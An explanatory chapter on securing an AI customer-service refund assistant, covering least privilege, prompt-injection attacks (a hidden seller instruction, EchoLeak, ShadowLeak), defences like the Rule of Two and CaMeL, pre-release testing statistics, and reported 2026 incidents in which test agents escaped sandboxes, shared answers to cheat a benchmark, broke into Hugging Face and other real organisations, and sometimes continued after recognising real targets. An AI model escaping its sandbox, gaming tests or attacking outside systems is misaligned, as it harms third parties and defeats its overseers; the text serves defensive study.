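A retailer with a security team, a tested open-weight model and a strong reason to keep its records in-house could reasonably host the model itself. A retailer with two engineers and no one on call at weekends would probably be safer using an established cloud provider's service under its own contract, with the model version fixed. It could still keep a small open-weight model on its own machine to sort emails for staff if the cloud service fails. That model wouldn't need the key to the payment service,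 and without it, a mistake in setting up the server couldn't trigger a refund.

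## Limiting what the system can read and do

Keeping the payment key off a backup server is an example of *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Since even the models that best resist a stranger's instructions occasionally follow them, the retailer should judge each permission by the most harmful request the model could make with it.

### Least privilege for the refund assistant

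#### An identity of its own

Giving the assistant a customer service employee's login would be the quickest way to connect it, but the payment records would then show the employee's name beside every refund the assistant made. The assistant could also do anything the employee can, perhaps including changing prices. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a register, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed.

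An identity shows which program is making a request, but not whether the request is proper. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting. The assistant can look up any order, so a customer might ask it for a neighbour's address. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. To prevent it, the retailer can ask customers to sign in, and have the orchestration code, not the model, pass the signed-in customer's identity to the order tool. The tool then opens only that customer's orders, whatever the model requests.

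#### Narrow, short-lived credentials

For each complaint, the retailer's software could issue a credential that permits reading only one customer's orders and expires after 15 minutes. The agencies describe a hypothetical customer support agent without such limits, which receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that initial authorization. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the agent to call account-management functions, and then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission at every request would give the retailer's systems a chance to block such actions.

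Short-lived credentials protect better against a one-time theft than against a continuing break-in. If the assistant's credentials expired within a few hours, a thief who copied them in the morning couldn't use them in the afternoon, but malware still running on the server could copy each new one.

#### Limits per action and in total

Besides the £100 limit on each refund, the payment tool could cap the daily total at, say, £1,000, allow only one refund per order, and block any refund larger than what the customer paid.

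An attacker could use up the daily refund total early in the day with small false claims, which would stop refunds for everyone else. When the assistant reaches the total, it should pass complaints to staff instead of rejecting them.

#### Approval for actions that can't be undone

Staff can reopen a complaint that the assistant closed by mistake, but money sent to a stranger's bank account is probably gone. The retailer could let the assistant close complaints and refund the original card by itself, but require staff to approve any payment to a new account. A delay can replace some approvals. If the payment tool holds every refund for a day, staff can cancel a suspicious batch before the money leaves.

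When the member of staff approves a refund, the approval should also specify the order, the amount and the account. Suppose she approves a £40 refund for the cracked kettle, but the software records only that the assistant may issue one refund. If the seller's hidden line takes effect first, his refund uses up the approval and the payment tool rejects the customer's. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that an email agent with this kind of approval can leak private data. Approving the exact message prevents an attacker from substituting another, although an attacker who can time the replies might still learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

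### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker can write
- a way to send data out.

To steal data this way, an attacker needs the model to have access to private data, to read the attacker's instructions on what to find and where to send it, and to have a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Besides email tools, data can leave through a program that loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click, because the address itself can contain the stolen data.

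Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw, and says the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. A company that connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single supplier can fix it. He distrusts filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, since attackers can try again.

#### EchoLeak

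Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and documents. It could retrieve text from incoming emails as well as internal files, and its answers could trigger requests to outside addresses. Each of these features is useful, but in 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that an attacker could combine them to steal data, a flaw they called EchoLeak. An email from a stranger could lead Copilot to gather data from elsewhere in the organisation and encode it in an outgoing request, without the victim clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes the attack as the first exploit of its kind in a live product.

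Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attacks on customers.

Copilot had leaked data by a similar route before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email led Copilot to hide inbox data in a link, which leaked the data only if the victim clicked it. The fix closed that way out but left the underlying combination in place, and EchoLeak exploited it without needing a click.

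A leak can bypass the victim's monitoring. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an outside address. The request came from the agent's servers, so the victim's browser and office network might have recorded nothing unusual.

The retailer can remove one path for leaks by having the assistant reply in plain text, with links only from a fixed list. Amazon similarly stopped its Q for Business assistant from displaying links after researchers found a leak.

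### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's three abilities concern the theft of data, but the dishonest seller wants money, and he can get it without learning anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both cases. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
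- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. The refund assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails (A), uses order records and the payment service (B), and sends refunds (C). The retailer could remove A by replacing emails with a web form on which customers pick an order and a type of fault from menus, so that they can't enter instructions. It could remove B by limiting the assistant to general questions about the refund policy. Or it could restrict C by having the assistant prepare refunds for staff to approve.

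Meta also lets an agent switch between combinations. It could, for example, browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent gives up its sending tool after reading an attacker's email but before fetching a secret, and can still leak private data that was already in its memory. Meta's sequence is therefore safe only if the agent starts with no private data.

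Dongol proves a more general result for agents that fix their plan in advance. If every tool an injection could use is removed before the agent first reads untrusted text, injections can't add leaks. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single tool call. The refund assistant couldn't issue refunds under this defense, because it would lose its refund tool before reading the complaint. The proof also covers only leaks, so it wouldn't apply to a theft that reveals no information.

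#### Harm when the rule is met

Suppose the retailer chooses the version in which staff approve every refund. The seller's hidden line now tells the assistant to write in its summary that the customer has phoned to confirm her new bank details. A member of staff reads the summary, sees nothing odd and approves the refund to the seller's account. The theft succeeds even though the system meets the Rule of Two.

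Meta acknowledges that designs that follow the rule can fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes by the agent or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer. In the refund example, the approval screen should show the account number from the order record beside the proposed one, so staff don't have to rely on the assistant's summary.

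### Two simpler designs

Some designs limit what hidden instructions can do even if the model follows them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs and applies them to ten imaginary applications, including a furniture retailer's customer service chatbot.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only translates a customer's message into one of a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the latest order. It never receives the result, so text in the order record can't influence what it does next. If the customer forwards the seller's note, the hidden line could still make the model pick the wrong action, but this does little harm if every action on the list is safe for the customer who has signed in. But the developers have to foresee every legitimate request, and the system can't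 help customers with unusual problems.

In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. For the cracked kettle, the plan might be to read the email, look up the order and issue a refund. Hidden text can't add a fourth step, but it can change the details of the existing ones. If the refund step takes its account number from the email, the seller can use hidden text to send the refund to their own account.

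The action-selector is safer for routine requests because the retailer's engineers can examine every possible action in advance. Plan-then-execute handles more varied complaints, but the retailer has to check where each detail of a tool call comes from.

### How CaMeL controls where data goes

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, automates that check. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. In the refund assistant, it could work as follows:

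1. **A trusted request.** The retailer's software asks the planning model to handle a complaint under the refund policy. The planning model never sees the email.
2. **A program.** The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks for the order number and type of fault, looks up the order, and issues a refund if the policy allows one.
3. **A reader without tools.** A second model reads the email and answers the program's questions in a fixed format, such as a number. It can't call tools, and the planning model doesn't see its answers.
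4. **Labels.** An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from. A value computed from the email carries the email's label too.
5. **A check before each action.** The interpreter compares the labels with the retailer's rules. One rule might be that a refund's account number must come from the order record.

Suppose the program also requests the customer's bank details from the reading model, and the hidden line causes the model to return the seller's details instead. Willison's original design would have used the seller's account number. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the number came from the email and either blocks the refund or refers it to a member of staff.

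Hidden text can still affect decisions that the program leaves to the reading model. If the text makes the model label an intact kettle as cracked, the program takes the branch that pays a refund. Researchers call this *branch steering*. CaMeL would send the money to the right customer, but it wouldn't stop her from collecting on a false claim, so the retailer still needs its limits.

#### What it costs and what it stops

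Willison quotes the designers' claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, messaging and travel. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on the original. The team split each AgentDojo assistant into a coordinating agent and several specialists, then ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, also protects messages between agents.

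| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL greatly benefited the older models that attackers could easily hijack. GPT-5.5 had no room to improve on this benchmark, but the researchers warn that the model might not resist stronger attacks designed for it. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is therefore its guarantee rather than these scores.

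Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. It reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the losses on the benchmarks arose because the planning model has to write a program that covers every possibility before any data is read. If a customer mentions halfway through her email that the toaster is broken too, an ordinary agent can look up a second order, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it.

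A retailer would lose more performance than these figures show, because the researchers set no rules about where data could go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's rules halved its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their paper presents a rival design, which they say did about as well with its rules on as CaMeL did with its rules off. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL also took significantly longer than simple filters, partly because it generates long programs.

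#### What the guarantee depends on

Under certain conditions, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan and that every tool call obeys the retailer's rules.

- **The request has to be trustworthy.** If the retailer passes the customer's email to the planning model as its request, the hidden line can shape the program itself.
- **The rules have to be right.** A rule that accepts account numbers from "customer messages" would let the theft through. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.
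- **The interpreter has to track every influence.** Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes", changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low, and sends an email if the flag still says "yes". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret and allows the email. Its recipient learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this gap, and another that reveals information when CaMeL retries a blocked program. Outsiders don't normally write the program, which makes the first gap harder to exploit.
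- **Labels have to survive when agents pass on work.** In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and a coordinator summarised them. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which treated everything it received as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database therefore made the third agent email the applicants' details to an outsider, although each agent was running CaMeL.

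Multi-CaMeL fixes the last problem by sending instructions and data separately. A retailer with a single assistant wouldn't need Multi-CaMeL unless it later added another agent, such as one for payments.

### What people miss when they approve actions

Meta's rule and CaMeL both refer some decisions to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. The evidence is mostly argument and anecdote. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. This shows that an expert can make mistakes, but it doesn't show how often staff approve bad requests from an AI agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give no measurements either.

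Reviewers who rarely see a bad request are likely to miss one. Suppose an employee at a retailer reviews 50 refunds a day and one in 500 is fraudulent. She will see one fraudulent request every two working weeks, on average. If the retailer asks her to approve only payments to new accounts, perhaps three a day, she has time to phone each customer.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can hide stolen data in an outgoing email using characters that don't appear on screen. Software can remove these characters before anyone reviews the email. The researchers also point out that few people can judge a technical command, and that actions are harder to review by voice than in writing.

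### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further than any of these designs. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all. For example, the retailer could add a button to its website that refunds cheap broken items automatically, without a language model.

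One objection is that following this advice makes agents much less useful. Taken strictly, it rules out the refund assistant, which handles money and customers' addresses. Meta concedes that even its own, looser rule is hard to apply to some of the uses people most want, because they run in the background, where asking for human approval would be disruptive.

The objection is weaker if the retailer can divide the task. Suppose staff spend 10 minutes on each of 400 complaints a week, and 280 of these request refunds of £20 or less to the original card. If the assistant settled those, staff would save about 47 of 67 hours, and the daily limit would cap losses at £1,000. The figures are invented, but many businesses probably have a similar mix of small routine cases and a few expensive ones. A company whose cases are nearly all large or unusual would save much less.

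The agencies recommend starting with little access and expanding it as an organisation learns how the agent behaves. They also describe human approval for high-stakes actions, so their guidance allows some work beyond trivial tasks. But a £20 limit on refunds doesn't make a customer's address any less sensitive. The retailer could give the assistant no access to addresses, since it doesn't need one to refund a card.

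## What tests before release can and cannot show

Even an assistant that can only refund £20 to a customer's card needs testing before anyone relies on it. But test results can mislead people who use them for a decision the test wasn't designed to support.

### Matching the test to the decision

A *capability test* measures what a model can do without restrictions. Developers use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI says in its technical report on a July 2026 incident that it runs its hacking tests without the filters its customers get, because the filters would hide the model's full ability. In *security red-teaming*, people attack the complete system with its safeguards on to find out whether those safeguards are good enough. A *regression test* repeats a fixed set of cases after a change to check that the new version does at least as well as the old one.

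| Test | What the retailer would do | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Give the model dummy order and payment tools without limits, and see whether it can split one large refund into many small ones | Which limits and approvals the refund tool needs |
| Security red-teaming | Attack the finished assistant through emails and attachments | Whether to launch, and what to fix first |
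| Regression test | Run the same past complaints and attack scenarios on the old and new versions | Whether to switch to the new version |

A capability test can make the finished product look more dangerous than it is. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. Red-teaming can understate the danger, because it reveals little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

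A regression test covers only failures that somebody thought to include. It is still worth repeating often because, as OpenAI's report points out, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together create a security gap, even if none of them looked important to security.

### What a thousand clean trials show

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 complaints through the assistant and it makes no serious mistake. As with repeated attacks, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the true failure rate. The retailer wants the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

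*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Under the *rule of three*, a system that passes *n* trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate could also be zero.

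A rate of 0.3% sounds small, but a large retailer's assistant might handle 100,000 messages a day:

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.47%, or 470 failures a day. Rewordings add little here too. If a tester produced the 1,000 complaints by rewording 50 originals, they might be worth little more than 50 independent trials, and the limit would then be about 6%.

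#### Why attackers break the calculation

The rule of three also assumes that the retailer's test messages and the real ones are drawn at random from the same pool. This is roughly true of messages from honest customers, at least until the mix of complaints changes at Christmas, but not of messages from thieves, who choose what to send.

Suppose one email in a million contains wording that makes the assistant approve a false claim. A test of 1,000 random emails has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and honest customers sending 100,000 emails a day would trigger it about once every ten days. A thief who discovers the wording can send it 500 times in a morning. The limit of 300 failures a day then no longer applies, and the loss depends on how long the thief keeps going and on the caps in the refund tool.

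Tests with adaptive attackers, like those used to compare models, measure how hard it is to find such wording. The retailer needs both that result and the failure rate on ordinary messages, and shouldn't average them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

An ordinary test records every safe answer as a pass, even if the model came close to giving a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measure how close the model comes and use this to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. Their measure is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer when asked a particular question once. If the model refuses a question 999 times in 1,000 and gives the harmful answer once, its elicitation probability for that question is 0.1%.

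Much of the risk comes from the few worst questions. The more questions people ask, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this often follows a regular curve, which the statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect:

*−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)*

Only one question in *n* has an elicitation probability above *Q*(*n*). The researchers estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger numbers of questions.

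Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from six to three. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in questions, a tester who has seen no harmful answers could predict that the worst of 10,000 questions will have a chance of about 1 in 32, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 6.

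#### How accurate the forecasts were

Researchers had a language model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also had the larger sets, so they could check the forecasts.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed on more than half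 of attempts.

A model can be likely to give a harmful answer even if each question is unlikely to produce one. If people ask 100,000 questions that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how models behave when no attacker is involved. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the answer a model picks from two options may not match what it does with real tools.

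#### Where the method stops

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, but popular services handle billions of requests. The method also shares the main weakness of the rule of three. Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't change tactics after a refusal.

The number of runs needed is another obstacle for the retailer. Collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 emails takes 100,000 runs, and an email with no failures in its 100 answers could still have a failure probability of up to 3%. In most of their experiments, the researchers avoided these repeated runs by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of text, but these may not be available for a rented model.

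A tester could instead search for the worst input, but Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others. Researchers are still working on how to estimate rare events in language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists seven papers on the subject from 2026 alone.

### Tests that reached real companies

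Testing can also cause harm. Developers turn safeguards off to test a model's hacking ability, so the model is often at its most dangerous during the test, and only the isolation of the test environment protects outsiders. In the summer of 2026, that isolation failed at several companies.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents could reach a shared internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages and had internet access. Agents found several previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get out of the sandboxes.

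| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave notes for one another in the package service and use it to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advises that the run needn't stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service. OpenAI repairs it and restarts the tests. |
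| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet again and find login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally made public. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, run commands on 41 of its production workers (programs that process datasets) and download four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
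| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the attack to its own agents and disclose its role. |

The agents were trying to get answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had far more computing time than customers get, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

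OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, and that within four hours they had a general method for getting the answers without solving the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked. Others refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Fortune reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things".

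OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't switched those monitors on for these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this, and OpenAI refined its monitoring methods with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the one on 27 June didn't stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings.

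The outside investigation was narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. Greenblatt says OpenAI didn't pay for the work and supplied about 1,300 transcripts.

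#### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models didn't need to escape the test machines, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps run its tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that the machines had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

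- **Opus 4.7** was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a database. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used that company's stolen credentials to go further into its systems.
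- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. That description fits Opus 4.7 poorly, since it continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also says the newest model behaved best, but this comparison rests on three incidents with different circumstances, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them.

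Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a review of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 96% chance of finding none. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

The retailer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if an invented seller's email address belonged to a real business, which would then receive test messages containing customers' details. To prevent this, the retailer can use web domains reserved for testing and check from inside the test machine that outside connections fail.

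#### Other tests

Google and Meta have reported similar escapes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs in July. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't a failure rate for products on sale.

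### When a model recognises a test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. The backdoored agent that waits for a date in 2026 was deliberately built to do this, but other models might recognize a test from details such as an obviously invented company or a payment service that never replies.

Suppose the refund assistant passes 1,000 trials, but in 800 of them it behaved well only because something marked the email as a test. Only the other 200 trials are evidence about real use. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be up to 1.5%, or 1,500 failures a day instead of 300. The retailer can't easily correct for this because it doesn't know which 800 trials to discard. Some models write out their reasoning, but a model may respond to a clue without mentioning it there.

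The ExploitGym agents reasoned about their test. Some had read the public research paper and code behind it, and concluded that the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning *metagaming*. The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the answer. Many already had the right answer when they continued the attack on Hugging Face, and continuing gained them nothing. In this case recognising the test made the models behave worse, so evaluators can't assume that it always makes a model look better behaved than it is.

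Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and took the real internet for a simulation. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection were real. It then concluded that the connection was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic points out that test designers often add realistic details. A realistic target therefore doesn't prove to a model that it has left the test.

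These cases show models reasoning about tests, but they don't measure how often recognising a test changes an ordinary safety score. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past complaints, with names and addresses removed, and by making the dummy services respond as the live ones do. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* cites a 2026 method that estimates failure rates from conversations resembling real use, though very rare failures are still hard to measure this way. Some behaviour will appear only after launch. In its slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute stresses that real users, data and tools continue to shape how a system behaves, and recommends evaluating it in operation as well.

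### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to use it for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI, the NIST centre that compared Chinese and US models, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

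According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a *control incident* as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection or a backdoor count as instructed. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore a control incident, but a refund sent because of the seller's hidden line would not be.

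#### What they ask for before a test begins

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several apply before anyone starts a run:

- **Approve the risk.** Staff assess the risks, and the test starts only if the organisation's leaders are satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs.
- **Restrict access.** Agents get only the access they need, on machines that serve for one run. They can contact only approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor.
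- **Look for hidden channels.** Testers search for places where agents could leave notes for one another or plant code that restarts later.
- **Prepare to stop.** The organisation builds ways to halt agents quickly and runs drills.
- **Test the monitors.** People attack the monitoring system before relying on it, and make sure that agents can't alter its logs.

The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. This seems reasonable after July, when agents used a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software to post messages and to get out of their environment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to expose its own, simpler problem.

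Before restarting after an incident, an organisation should confirm that its new controls would have caught what happened, for example by replaying the agent's actions. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July although the leaders of its incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. By the next day, agents had built another message board. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

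Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but this advice may be hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because tests generate more data than people can read. Human reviewers could check a sample, but judging by Anthropic's six runs, a small sample would probably miss rare incidents.

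The practices contain little new to security specialists. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, describes them as a checklist of existing methods. NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a second part may cover AI systems that malfunction and cause harm, even without an attack.

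#### Who protects the people outside?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company that might benefit if potential victims spent more on defence, but the criticism has some merit. The practices mainly address the organisations that run the tests, and those organisations can ignore them.

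The agencies ask testers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through on the way to another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. But testers can do this only after the damage is done and they have noticed it. Hugging Face detected and announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although its earliest incidents dated from April.

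Warning outsiders in advance would be difficult, because nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had expected these organisations to become targets. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on how well the tester isolates the test, which they cannot check themselves. The agencies recommend independent external auditors, who could check the isolation if developers gave them access.

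## Releasing, updating and withdrawing a system

After testing, the retailer still has to move its customers to the new version without exposing all of them at once to any faults the tests missed. Most methods come from ordinary software, where engineers release a change in stages and reverse it if it goes wrong.

### One change to the refund assistant

Suppose the supplier offers a newer model that misreads fewer American dates. An engineer at the retailer proposes switching to it and deletes a paragraph of the standing instructions that only the old model needed.

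Her first job is to record exactly what is in the new version: the dated version of the model, the instructions, the policy documents and their index, the tool definitions, the filter's threshold, and a lock file for the software packages. If she recorded the model only as "latest", the retailer could test one model and launch another, and it would have no definite version to go back to.

A colleague then reviews the changes and can spot an extra zero in a refund limit, or a credential that grants more access than it needs to. But he can't review the weights, and he may not foresee what deleting the paragraph will do.

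Next, the engineers run past complaints and the 40 attack scenarios through both versions, and check that every tool call has the format the payment service expects. The results determine whether the new version passes the *release gate*, the set of conditions it must meet before release. The retailer should set the gate before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent a month on a version will be tempted to relax the conditions. The gate might require that no attack sends money to a stranger, that the new version settles at least as many honest complaints as the old one, and that someone has answered in writing every concern from staff who tried the new version.

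If the new version passes, the engineers run it on copied traffic. The old version keeps answering customers while the new one works on a copy of each email with dummy tools, and the engineers compare the two. This tests the new version on this week's emails, which no stored test set contains. The dummy tools are essential because, with the real refund tool, the new version could issue every refund a second time. The new version's replies aren't sent, so this step can't show how customers would react to them.

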